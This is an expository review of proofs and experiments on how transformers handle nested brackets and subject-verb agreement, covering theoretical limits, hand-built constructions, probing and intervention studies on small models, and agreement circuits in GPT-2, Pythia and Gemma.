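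## Proofs about what transformers can compute on nested brackets

Experiments on particular models cannot show what transformers in general can compute, so theorists have tried to settle the question with proofs about strings of brackets, which have nesting but no words. An early theorem from 2019 established that transformers of fixed size cannot handle brackets nested without limit. Two years later, another team proved that two layers are enough if the nesting depth is limited, and their network solves the problem without a stack.

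### Nesting without words

A Dyck language is the set of correctly nested strings of *k* types of brackets. With three types, `([{}])` belongs to the language, but `([)]` does not, because its pairs cross. An opening bracket corresponds to a subject and a closing bracket to its verb, and bracket type can stand for grammatical number. With square brackets for plurals and round ones for singulars, "The keys that the man holds are" becomes `[()]`. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, so a level-1 sentence reaches depth 2 and a level-2 sentence reaches depth 3.

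A machine with a stack can check whether brackets are correctly nested. On `([{}])`, it puts the three openers on the stack one by one. At `}` it removes the top item, `{`, and checks that the types match, then does the same for `]` and `)`. The string is correct if every closer matches and the stack ends up empty. At any point, the only closer that can come next is the partner of the top item.

Brackets matter to theorists because Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be derived from a Dyck language by filtering its strings with a finite-state machine and relabelling the symbols. A context-free language is one whose grammar builds sentences from rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". Real sentences are harder than brackets in one respect, because a reader has to work out that "man" needs a verb and "cabinets" does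 not, while each bracket shows whether it opens or closes a pair.

### The limit on unbounded nesting

Michael Hahn, who later led the reading-time study based on imperfect memory, proved the 2019 theorem in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. He considered transformers with a fixed number of layers and heads that read longer and longer strings.

His first result is about hard attention, a simplification in which each head copies from only the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, Hahn can set a small share of the brackets so that they capture every head's attention. The output then depends on only a fixed number of the other brackets, however long the string is. To apply this to a single bracket type, he sets the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing brackets, and uses at most another tenth to capture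 the heads. At least half the brackets remain free, and whether the string is balanced depends on them, but nearly all of them have no effect on the output. The transformer must therefore misclassify some strings, even with unlimited precision.

Hahn notes that a hard-attention transformer can recognise a string of openers followed by the same number of closers, however deeply nested, since it only has to check for a closer in the first half or an opener in the second. The level-2 cat sentence has this shape, with three subjects followed by three verbs. The transformer fails on long strings in which openers and closers can mix freely.

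Real transformers use soft attention, in which a head spreads its weight over many positions. If all the scores lie between −*A* and *A*, the largest share that one of *n* positions can receive is

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-2A}}$$

With *A* = 3, a head can put 97 per cent of its weight on one position out of 12, but at most 29 per cent on one out of 1,000 and 1 per cent on one out of 40,000. Hahn uses this dilution to prove his second result, that changing a single bracket other than the last changes the final output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. In a long enough string, the transformer can no longer give clearly different probabilities to `)` and `]`, although only one of them is correct.

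The second result is weaker than the first because it assumes that no step in the network magnifies small differences by more than a fixed factor. It also limits the model's probabilities rather than its accuracy. A model that always gives the correct closing bracket a probability of 51 per cent and the wrong one 49 per cent still chooses correctly every time by picking the more probable one. Hahn explains that an equally strong result for soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

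Both results concern strings whose length grows without limit. Hahn adds that for any maximum length, a transformer can be built that makes no errors up to that length, but that longer limits need more layers, more heads or larger weights.

### Two networks for limited depth

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) allows at most *D* brackets to be open at once and constructs two transformers that handle strings of any length *n* within that limit. In the table, O(log *k*) means that a quantity grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *k*.

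| | Cancelling pairs | Matching depths |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge a whole string | Predict the next bracket |
| Layers | *D* + 1 | 2 |
| Attention | Hard, in both directions | Soft, to earlier positions only |
| Numbers stored per position and layer | O(log *k*) | O(log *k*) |
| Bits per number | O(log *n*) | O(log *n*) |

In the first network, each bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. On `([{}])`, the first layer cancels the curly pair, the second the square pair and the third the round pair. A fourth layer checks for errors and leftover brackets. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) works through a similar construction for depth 2, in which each layer marks adjacent pairs and the next layer skips them. Each additional level of nesting requires another layer, and the heads must attend to later tokens, which a model that predicts the next word cannot do.

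The second network needs only two layers for any *D*, and it works from left to right.

### Matching depths by hand

After each bracket, the depth-matching network does three things:

1. It counts the openers so far and subtracts the closers, which gives the current depth.
2. It finds the latest opener that had this same depth.
3. It reads off the closer that this opener requires.

On `([{}]`, the steps give:

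| Bracket read | Openers minus closers | Latest opener at that depth | Closer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `[` | `]` |
| `{` | 3 | `{` | `}` |
| `}` | 2 | `[` | `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `)` |

After `}`, the latest opener is `{`, which is already closed. The method skips it because `{` had depth 3 and the current depth is 2. The method never picks a closed opener, because closing an opener lowers the depth below that opener's own. Only a newer opener can bring the depth back up to that level, and the newer one is then the latest at that depth.

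The same steps work on "The keys that the man holds" if subjects count as openers and verbs as closers:

| Word read | Subjects minus verbs | Latest subject at that depth | Verb required |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 1 | keys | plural |
| man | 2 | man | singular ("holds") |
| holds | 1 | keys | plural ("are") |

Lewis and Vasishth's retrieval model has no cue that identifies "dog" as the subject of "chased" in the level-2 cat sentence. Depth would provide one, because the depth after "owned" is 2 and "dog" is the only subject with that depth. Hahn had noticed that self-attention resembles retrieval models of this kind, which predict difficulty with centre-embedding because they cannot count brackets. Yao and colleagues' network shows that attention can count them, at least up to a limit.

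The method can also fail if a model counts the attractor "cabinets" in "The keys that the man near the cabinets" as a subject. The model then reaches depth 3, finds "cabinets" and predicts "hold" instead of "holds", the usual error in the PSP condition. Its count is still one too high after the inner verb, so it next finds "man" and predicts "is" instead of "are". Chinchilla without a prompt nearly always got the inner verb of PSP sentences wrong but the outer verb right, so a simple miscount does not explain its errors unless its tendency to predict plurals hid the second mistake.

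### How attention does the counting

In the first layer, a head gives equal weight to every bracket so far, counting each opener as +1 and each closer as −1. The resulting average is the depth *d* divided by the position *i*. For `([{}]` the averages are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first three are identical although the depths are 1, 2 and 3.

To remove the division by *i*, the network forms two numbers, *d*/*i* and (*D* + 2 − *d*)/*i*, and rescales the pair to length 1. With *D* = 3, the pair is (1, 1.5) after `[` at position 2, and (0.5, 0.75) after `}` at position 4. Both rescale to about (0.55, 0.83), which is the code for depth 2. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, does the rescaling. Hahn's second result does not apply to this network because the rescaling magnifies small differences by a factor that grows with the length of the string, and his proof allows no such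 step.

The second layer compares the current position *i* with each position *j* up to and including it:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = 20D^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) + 2\,o_j + \frac{j}{n}$$

Here **d** is the depth code, and *o* is 1 for an opener and 0 for a closer. The first term favours positions with the same depth, the second favours openers, and the last breaks ties in favour of the latest. After `}` in the six-bracket string, the scores are 171.7 for `(`, 182.3 for `[`, 168.7 for `{` and 180.7 for `}` itself. The head copies from `[`, the highest. (Strictly, this head uses hard attention, which soft attention can imitate if the scores are large enough.)

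The transformer uses the input itself as memory instead of building a stack. When `}` arrives, the vector for `{` stays in place, and later positions skip it because it has the wrong depth. As with the queue in the experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues, the output matches that of a stack although the procedure differs. A stack holds at most *D* items, while the transformer needs more storage and time because it keeps a vector for every bracket it has read and compares each new bracket with all of them.

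### What a recurrent network has to store

A recurrent network cannot look back at its input, so its state must identify every bracket that is still open. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, worked out how large the state has to be. With *k* types and *m* open brackets, there are $k^m$ possible sequences to tell apart. A network with *d* units of *p* bits each has $2^{dp}$ possible states, so

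$$2^{dp} \geq k^m \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d \geq \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}$$

No recurrent method can use less memory. Hewitt and colleagues then designed networks that come within a constant factor of this minimum. Their LSTM divides its memory cells into *m* slots and uses them as a stack. At an opener, the input gate writes into the first free slot. At a closer, the forget gate erases the last full slot, and the output gate passes only the top of the stack to the rest of the network. This takes $3m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - m$ units, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For 100,000 types and a depth of 3, this is 150 units, whereas a design with a separate unit for every possible state would need about 10<sup>20</sup>.

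Agreement has only two types, singular and plural, so the formula gives four units for depth 2 and six for depth 3. The networks in which Lakretz and colleagues found number units had 1,300 units and still lost the inner subject's number in Long-Nested sentences, which reach only depth 2. They had far more units than they needed to store a second number, so the cause must be what they learned to store during training. This supports the remark by Lakretz and colleagues that the capacity of such networks reflects their training text.

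Yao and colleagues claim that transformers need less memory than recurrent networks, because a transformer needs O(log *k*) numbers per position regardless of depth, while a recurrent network needs O(*m* log *k*). This comparison understates the transformer's memory use because it counts only one position, and a transformer has as many positions as the string has brackets. The transformer's numbers also need more bits as the string gets longer, unlike the recurrent network's.

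### Position and precision

The depth-matching network receives each bracket's position as a single number, *i*/*n*, which is not how language models usually encode position. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can work without any positional encoding, using only a start marker and the usual rule that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the start marker a smaller share with each new bracket, so the size of that share indicates the position.

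Hayakawa and Sato's network uses the first layer to work out positions, the second to count depth and the third to retrieve the closing bracket that is due, if any. Three layers are enough to predict the next bracket and five to decide whether a whole string is correctly nested, with O(log *k*) numbers per position and no limit on depth. Yao and colleagues had already extended their two-layer network to unlimited depth, but it needed extra information about position and length. Neither result contradicts Hahn's, because both rely on layer normalisation, and Hayakawa and Sato also assume unlimited precision. They put the layer normalisation in an unusual place and do not know whether their proofs require it there.

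Yao and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer cannot recognise brackets nested to depth 2 in arbitrarily long strings unless its numerical precision grows at least in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the string length, because it otherwise cannot distinguish positions. Soft attention has a similar problem. At position 10,000, the first layer's average is 0.0001 for depth 1 and 0.0002 for depth 2, and rounding can erase the difference.

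*Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) studies transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding. Some heads attend to every symbol so far, and others only to the last few. With one type of bracket, these transformers can recognise strings of depth 1, such as `()()()`, but not strings of depth up to 2.

That theorem does not rule out transformers handling "The cat that the dog chased meowed", even though the sentence is at level 1, which corresponds to depth 2. The theorem is about strings of every length, and seven words pose no problem of precision. The difficulty arises with very long strings that keep moving between depths 1 and 2, which no English sentence does.

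### From brackets to grammars

In most grammars, the symbols do not mark where each phrase begins and ends. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, extended the analysis to context-free grammars whose trees all have the same depth *d*. These grammars have no recursive rules, so each level of embedding needs its own rules. Their transformer has *d* blocks with attention, followed by 5*d* + 7 feedforward layers. It works upwards from the words, with each block combining the phrases of one level into those of the next.

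The size depends on the number of different tree shapes, because every block needs a separate attention head for each one. Three noun phrases, each with or without an adjective, already give eight shapes. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their bound too loose for real collections of text. These heads attend by position alone, unlike those in the second layer of the depth-matching network.

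Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, removed the limit on depth and allowed any context-free grammar. Their transformer repeats some of its layers more often for longer inputs, about log *N* times for *N* symbols, and adds blank symbols at the end as working space. In general it needs on the order of $N^6$ blanks. If every sentence has only one possible structure, as every Dyck string does, $N^3$ are enough, though the layers must then repeat about (log *N*)<sup>2</sup> times. For 20 words, ignoring constant factors, that reduces the number of blanks from 64 million to 8,000.

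### Weights that training may not find

All the positive results show that suitable weights exist, and none shows that training will find them. Jerad and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers and ones with repeated layers and blanks. On some of the harder languages, including Dyck strings with two bracket types, the second kind was 4 to 8 percentage points more accurate, although Hayakawa and Sato had proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for Dyck strings. Nandakumar and colleagues likewise leave open how training would arrive at a network like theirs. (Small transformers trained on brackets do learn to attend to the latest unclosed opener, as Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found.)

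The limit on unbounded nesting may never matter for human language. Karlsson's deepest written examples were level 3, or depth 4. With two bracket types and at most four open brackets, a stack has only 31 possible contents, few enough for a network to learn each one separately. Correct answers on sentences people write therefore cannot show whether a model has a general rule for nesting.

These theorems also cannot explain the failures. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, compared with two in the depth-matching network, and a Long-Nested sentence has about a dozen words. GPT-2 was therefore well within the range where suitable weights exist when it fell below chance on the inner verb. The proofs don't predict which verb a trained model will get wrong, either. The depth-matching network finds the middle opener as reliably as the outer one, so a transformer that used it perfectly would not have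 the trouble people have with the middle verb.

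## What small transformers learn when trained on nested brackets

Two layers are enough to match nested brackets, but a trained network may use a different method from the one in the proof. To find out, researchers train small transformers on bracket strings and examine what happens inside them. Brackets suit this work because researchers know the correct contents of the stack at every step. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that this gives probes and interventions exact targets. For example, researchers can test a claim that part of a network tracks depth by comparing its activity with the true depth at each bracket.

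A network can contain information without using it. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the network's activity, and it is used if the network's output depends on it, which researchers test by removing or changing the information. For example, a probe could probably read a bracket's position in the string even if the network doesn't use position to match brackets, because most transformers add position to their input.

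### Blocking one attention link

Sharma and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, one attention head per layer, and a residual stream of 16, 32 or 64 numbers at each position. The training strings had 20 bracket types and reached depth 10, which corresponds to level 9 in a sentence. The main measure was long-distance accuracy, the share of correct predictions for closers at least ten positions after their openers. The models scored between 98.2 and 100 per cent. Scores were similar on four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types and depth 18.

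They looked for three quantities inside the models: the depth, the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs, and the top of the stack, which is the latest opener not yet closed. The probe results below come from the basic task with 64 numbers per position.

| Quantity | How well a probe read it | Intervention | Change in long-distance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Correlation of 0.67 with the true value | Remove the decoded directions from the residual stream | 0 (harder tasks) |
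| Distance | Correlation of 0.35 | Remove 2 decoded directions | 0 (basic task) |
| Top of the stack | 100 per cent correct | Block attention to the matching opener | −0.967 (harder tasks) |

Blocking a randomly chosen attention link instead reduced performance by only 0.014. The second layer normally gave at least about 98 per cent of its attention to the matching opening bracket, which would have received less than 2 per cent if attention were spread evenly.

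A drop of 0.967 in accuracy leaves the models at about chance. With 20 bracket types, accuracy fell to 4.6 per cent, where chance is 5 per cent. With 40 types, it fell to between 2 and 3 per cent, where chance is 2.5 per cent. The models evidently had no other way to determine which type of closer was due.

The results for depth and distance are harder to interpret. The distance probe was poor, so the fact that removing its directions didn't affect accuracy is little evidence about distance. Removing decoded directions can also miss information that a model certainly uses. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the top of the stack, and the effect was much smaller than that of blocking attention. The type of the matching opener has to pass through the residual stream to reach the output, so the method must have left enough of that information in place.

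### Where depth matters

To find where in the network the correct answer appears, they used activation patching. They changed the type of one opener so that the model predicted the wrong closer. Then they copied activity from the run with the original string into the run with the altered one, at the position where the closer was due. Copying activity from before the second layer's attention never corrected the prediction, and copying it from after that point always did. The perfect recovery was bound to happen, as they acknowledge, because no later step uses information from other positions. The failure before that point is more informative because it shows that the position has no usable information about the bracket type until the second layer's attention brings it there.

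This timing may explain the result on depth. The probes read the residual stream after the second layer, and the description of the experiment suggests that the depth directions were removed there too. By then the model has already found the opener and no longer needs the depth.

In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Sharma and colleagues removed decoded directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes. Removing 8 dimensions lowered the share of attention on the matching opener by 0.78, and removing 32 lowered it by 0.89. Keeping only those dimensions also did harm, so the model needs both them and other information to direct its attention. The experiment lacks a comparison with random directions, which matters because removing 8 random directions from the residual stream had cut accuracy by 0.485.

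Together, the experiments fit the depth-matching method, in which the first layer counts depth and the second uses it to choose an opening bracket. A network using this method would need depth before the second layer's attention but not after it. The claim that depth is decodable but not used therefore holds only after that point in the network.

### One subject and several distractors

Sharma and colleagues repeated the work with sentences made from a template. Each had one subject, up to three prepositional phrases with nouns of either number (as in "The keys near the cabinet by the doors"), and a final marker where the model had to choose a singular or plural verb. Four models with different random starting weights chose correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, however many phrases separated the subject from the verb. Blocking the second layer's link from the verb to the subject reduced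 three of them to chance. The fourth also relied on the first layer and failed only when the links in both layers were blocked.

This test has attractors but no nesting. Only one subject needs a verb, and it comes before the phrases that describe it, so a model can succeed by finding the first noun. That strategy gives the wrong subject for the inner verb of a Long-Nested sentence, so the results do not show that a small transformer can match two subjects to their verbs.

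### Other ways to match brackets

Training does not always produce the same mechanism. One of the additional bracket models that Sharma and colleagues trained was about as accurate as the others but relied on the first layer's attention instead of the second's. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports much more variety on an easier task, with two bracket types, depth 4 and fewer than 28 brackets. Those models also had two layers with one head each, and all predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy.

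Forty models that differed only in their random starting weights learned different attention patterns. On one test string, the sum of squared differences between two models' attention weights averaged 2.20, compared with 2.85 for patterns chosen at random. Most of the learned patterns did not pick out the latest open bracket.

Wen and colleagues also proved that no such pattern is necessary. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer provides the type and depth of each bracket. Such a network can predict correctly at any length if the contributions of each matched pair cancel in the second layer. Attention spread evenly over the whole string is enough. Each opener adds a vector that stands for its type and depth, and its closer adds the opposite vector. After `([{}`, the sum is

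$$\mathbf{b}_{\text{round},1}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{square},2}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{curly},3}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{curly},3}=\mathbf{b}_{\text{round},1}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{square},2}$$

The deepest remaining vector is the one for the square bracket, so the network's later steps predict `]`. This network never searches for the matching opening bracket. When Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent.

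Blocking the link to the latest open bracket would also ruin the prediction in a network that works by cancellation, because it removes the one vector that identifies the bracket type. But blocking a different link in such a network would often break up a matched pair and leave a stray vector in the sum. The small effect of blocking random links is therefore better evidence that the models of Sharma and colleagues retrieve a single open bracket than the large effect of blocking the link to that bracket.

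The two teams' models may differ because of the size of the task. Cancellation works most cleanly when each combination of type and depth has its own direction. Two types and a depth of 4 require 8 directions, which fit easily into vectors of 50 numbers. Twenty types and a depth of 10 require 200, but the largest models of Sharma and colleagues had only 64 numbers per position. This explanation is a guess, since a network can also let directions overlap and tolerate some interference.

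Attention patterns that look meaningful can mislead too. Wen and colleagues trained other models to copy bracket strings, a task that doesn't require tracking structure and that a transformer can do through the residual stream without using attention. Some of these models' heads still attended mainly to closing brackets, a pattern that suggests they were tracking structure.

However, models with different weights can still use the same procedure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that two-layer models trained on three bracket types from independent starts ended up with different weights and different ways of labelling the same features. To tell whether two models work differently, researchers have to compare how the models respond to interventions, as well as their weights or attention patterns.

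### Counting brackets and parsing grammars

Counting is easier to find inside a network than a full stack is. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained transformers with one layer and four heads on four languages. One language had a single bracket type, and the others mixed two, four or six types freely, so that `([)]` was as acceptable as `([])`. A model needs only a count of open brackets of each type to predict which brackets can come next.

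Probes could read these counts accurately from the models' activations. When Tiwari and colleagues trained the probes on random labels, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the probes are unlikely to have merely memorised their training data. The probes also detected depth in a transformer whose weights came directly from a hand-written counting program.

The paper describes these counts as stack-like, but none of the four languages requires a stack. With one bracket type, all the openers are interchangeable, and in the mixed languages, brackets of different types can close in any order. By contrast, a reader who knew only that one singular and one plural subject still needed verbs could not tell which verb form should come first. Tiwari and colleagues did not intervene on the models and do not claim that the counts affect the predictions.

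In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers on artificial context-free grammars whose symbols, like words, do not mark where phrases begin and end. Each grammar had seven levels. A symbol at one level expanded into two or three at the next, so strings could be up to 729 symbols long. The hardest grammars had only three distinct symbols at the bottom level, so a short stretch of text could belong to many phrases. The transformers were the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer.

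The models learned to produce strings that nearly always obeyed the rules, although the training strings were not labelled with phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes to identify the phrase that each symbol belonged to at each level. On the hardest grammar, the probes were 100 per cent accurate for the smallest phrases and 85.9 per cent for the largest. Probes on an untrained network of the same design were 71.3 and 68.6 per cent accurate. The model's training therefore explains only part of the high score for small phrases, because a probe can often identify them from nearby symbols.

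The attention heads also tended to link the end of a phrase with the ends of neighbouring phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li think this pattern resembles dynamic programming, the standard way to parse such grammars. A dynamic-programming parser works out which short stretches could be phrases, stores the results, and combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. A network that did this would need to fetch information from the end of the previous phrase.

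Their comparison models make this less certain. One design based attention only on the distance between positions, and another took fixed averages over stretches of different lengths. Neither used the string's content to set its attention, yet both learned the harder grammars better than the standard GPT-2 design. The best results came from attention that could use both content and relative position. Attention to phrase boundaries may therefore help, but a model can learn much of the grammar without it. The evidence for dynamic programming comes from probes and attention patterns, and no experiment blocked the links between phrase ends in a trained model.

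### Structure learned late

If training ends too soon, a model may seem unable to learn nesting. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained models with 2 to 10 layers on brackets of 20 types up to depth 10, then tested them on strings whose sequence of openers and closers had not occurred in training. Accuracy on strings like those in training levelled off early, but accuracy on the new sequences kept improving long afterwards, in some cases until it was almost perfect.

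They found the same delay in two tasks with English sentences. In one, the model changed a sentence into the present tense and had to choose the verb form. Agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the nearest noun gave the same answer in the training sentences but different answers in the test sentences. In the other task, the model turned statements into questions, and again both a rule based on structure and a rule based on word order fitted the training data. Earlier researchers had stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentences stopped rising. At that point, average accuracy on the test sentences was below 50 per cent in both tasks. With further training, it reached roughly 80 per cent.

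Models of medium depth did best on the English tasks, and those with very few or very many layers often failed. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate each model's internal activity, and the approximation was closest in the models with the best number of layers. No one altered the tree-like structure to see whether performance changed, so it may accompany good generalisation without causing it.

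Length may partly explain the delay on brackets. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the bracket test in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* and noticed that strings with familiar arrangements are much shorter than typical training strings, so they tested short and long strings separately. Their models still mastered new arrangements later than familiar ones.

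### Deeper than the training strings

A network that had learned a general rule for nesting should be able to handle brackets nested more deeply than those in its training data. Few of these studies tested networks on deeper nesting.

| Study | Deepest training strings | Test beyond the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Depth 10 to 18 | None for the models | – |
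| Wen and colleagues | Depth 4 | Strings of 400 to 500 brackets, no deeper | Well short of perfect |
| Tiwari and colleagues | No fixed limit on depth | None | – |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Seven grammar levels | None with more levels | – |
| Murty and colleagues | Depth 10 | New arrangements, no deeper | Almost perfect in some cases, after long training |
| Friedman and colleagues | Depth 10 | Strings up to depth 20 | About 75 per cent correct |

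Sharma and colleagues trained a depth probe on strings up to depth 4 and tested it on strings that reached depth 8 or more. The probe's correlation with the true depth fell from 0.67 to 0.38. The greater depths were new only to the probe, because the transformer had been trained on strings up to depth 10.

Wen and colleagues improved performance on long strings by placing matched brackets in front of a string during training and penalising the model if its predictions for the string changed. This encourages the effects of completed pairs to cancel. The improvement suggests that ordinary training had found only an approximate solution, whose small errors added up over hundreds of brackets. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that success on longer inputs also depends strongly on how a transformer encodes position. The paper compared the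 predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained models on a range of tasks. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy, partly because many of the latter are based on hand-built networks that training may not find.

Only Friedman and colleagues tested depth directly. Their two-layer models were perfect on familiar structures and nearly perfect on new ones of the same depth. On deeper strings they scored 75 per cent, far above the 5 per cent expected from guessing among 20 bracket types, so they had learned something that extends past depth 10. But that score is an average over all the long-distance closers in those strings, including closers at familiar depths. When the models predicted the wrong closer at moderate depths, they often attended to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. The recurrent networks that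 Lakretz and colleagues tested on artificial languages also failed beyond their training depth, but a transformer still has access to every opener and fails by selecting the wrong one.

The study mainly tested explanations of such models, which researchers often simplify before interpreting. Friedman and colleagues reduced the queries and keys of the second layer from 32 dimensions to 4. On familiar structures, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original almost 100 per cent of the time. It also appeared to use the depth-matching method, with a first layer that attended broadly and a second that found an opener at the right depth. But on new or deeper structures, its predictions diverged from the original's and were usually worse. The strongest dimensions mostly recorded a bracket's approximate depth and whether that depth was odd or even. The model needed weaker dimensions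 to tell neighbouring odd depths or neighbouring even depths apart.

A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. This hardly changed the predictions up to depth 10, but on deeper strings the simplified model did slightly better than the original. The original sometimes weighted the right opener most heavily but spread too much attention over other brackets, so its prediction was wrong. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring bracket would have expected the model to succeed in those cases.

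Friedman and colleagues repeated the first test with four-layer models trained on Java functions nested up to depth 3. The simplified models were about as faithful on deeper functions as on familiar ones. The researchers suggest that in real code, unlike random brackets, the surrounding text helps to predict which bracket comes next. Meaning helps in a similar way in ordinary sentences. For example, readers can tell which noun is the subject of "view" when the choice is between a curator and a tapestry. An incorrect account of how a model handles nesting could therefore pass every test on natural sentences and fail only on sentences like Hardt's, where meaning gives no clue.

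## How pretrained transformers carry agreement across a clause

For a string of brackets, researchers know what a network has to keep track of at every step. For an English sentence they don't, so studies of pretrained models usually start from an agreement test, such as the choice between "are" and "is" after "The keys that the man holds". Researchers change the activity inside the model until its preference for the right verb weakens or reverses, which tells them which parts carry the number of "keys" to the verb. Their results suggest four steps:

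1. At "keys", neurons in the early and middle layers register a plural.
2. At "that", other parts of the model register the start of a relative clause.
3. At "holds", the last word before the verb, an attention head brings in the plural from earlier positions.
4. In the layers above, a few neurons turn that signal into a higher probability for "are".

These steps are pieced together from several models, and the evidence for them is uneven and mostly about the outer verb. There has been much less research on the inner verb, which GPT-2 and Chinchilla got wrong in the PSP condition.

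### Adjacent and separated verbs in GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for the neurons behind agreement in five sizes of GPT-2 and in two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They first measured how strongly each model's verb choice depends on the subject:

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{P(\text{right verb} \mid \text{singular subject})}{P(\text{wrong verb} \mid \text{singular subject})} \times \frac{P(\text{right verb} \mid \text{plural subject})}{P(\text{wrong verb} \mid \text{plural subject})} - 1$$

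When the verb directly followed its subject, GPT-2's total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000. If the model preferred the correct verb equally strongly for singular and plural subjects, its odds of choosing that verb would be between about 32 to 1 and 71 to 1. Adverbs between the subject and verb raised the effect, while a phrase or clause containing another noun lowered it. Two adverbs put as many words between the subject and verb as a prepositional phrase does, so the extra noun matters more than the distance.

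A general preference for plural verbs cancels out in this product, so Finlayson and colleagues also looked at the two ratios separately. In GPT-2 Medium, the ratio was higher for plural subjects in every construction. They also tested inner verbs, in phrases like "The friends that the lawyer likes". A plural outer noun greatly weakened the preference for the right verb when the inner subject was singular, and greatly strengthened it when the inner subject was plural. GPT-2 rarely gets the inner verb of a Short-Nested sentence wrong, but it prefers the right verb by only a small margin, even without an added attractor.

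To find the neurons responsible for agreement, the researchers set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had if the subject's number were switched. When subject and verb were adjacent, the neurons' effects grew steadily towards the top layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet showed only one.

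In a Short-Nested sentence, as in "The keys that the man holds", the inner verb directly follows its subject. Adding "near the cabinets" after "man" makes the sentence Long-Nested, which introduces a misleading noun and separates "man" from its verb. If the same pattern holds for nested sentences, GPT-2 handles the inner verb of a Long-Nested sentence in the same way as the outer verb. Finlayson and colleagues did not test Long-Nested sentences. Their experiments on attention heads gave no consistent results, so they could not say how number information passes from one word to another.

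### Features that mark the clause

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore broke down the activity of Pythia-70M into learned features, as Solinsky and Pakhomov later did. Marks and colleagues estimated how much each feature affected the choice of verb and kept the most important ones. On average across four constructions, fewer than 100 components explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

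The researchers then examined one circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does". The circuit has two routes from subject to verb. In one, features that detect the subject's number promote matching verb forms in general. In the other, features that respond to the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the verb is expected.

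In Pythia-70M, the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", shares over 85 per cent of its features with the circuit for agreement across a relative clause. The model apparently handles both interruptions in much the same way. The circuit for the verb inside a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", overlaps less with these two. It resembles the circuit for a simple sentence, in which number detectors feed directly into features that promote a verb form. This is consistent with the difference in GPT-2 between verbs adjacent to their subjects and verbs separated from them.

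Clause marking is the part of the account with the weakest evidence. The circuit that Marks and colleagues examined by hand has 86 components but recovers only 21 per cent of the model's performance on those sentences, and they found it in a very small model.

### A single direction for number

The evidence for the attention head is stronger. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used activation patching on Gemma 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The test sentences start with phrases like "The executive that embarrassed", and the model must choose between "has" and "have" after the clause. The subject's number reached the last position mainly through one attention head in layer 13.

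The head's output varied along a single direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. One neuron in the same layer responds to that direction. It promotes words such as "are" and "were" when its activity is positive, and words such as "is" and "has" when it is negative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model processed Spanish ones. This switched Gemma's predictions from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. Its other top predictions hardly changed. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

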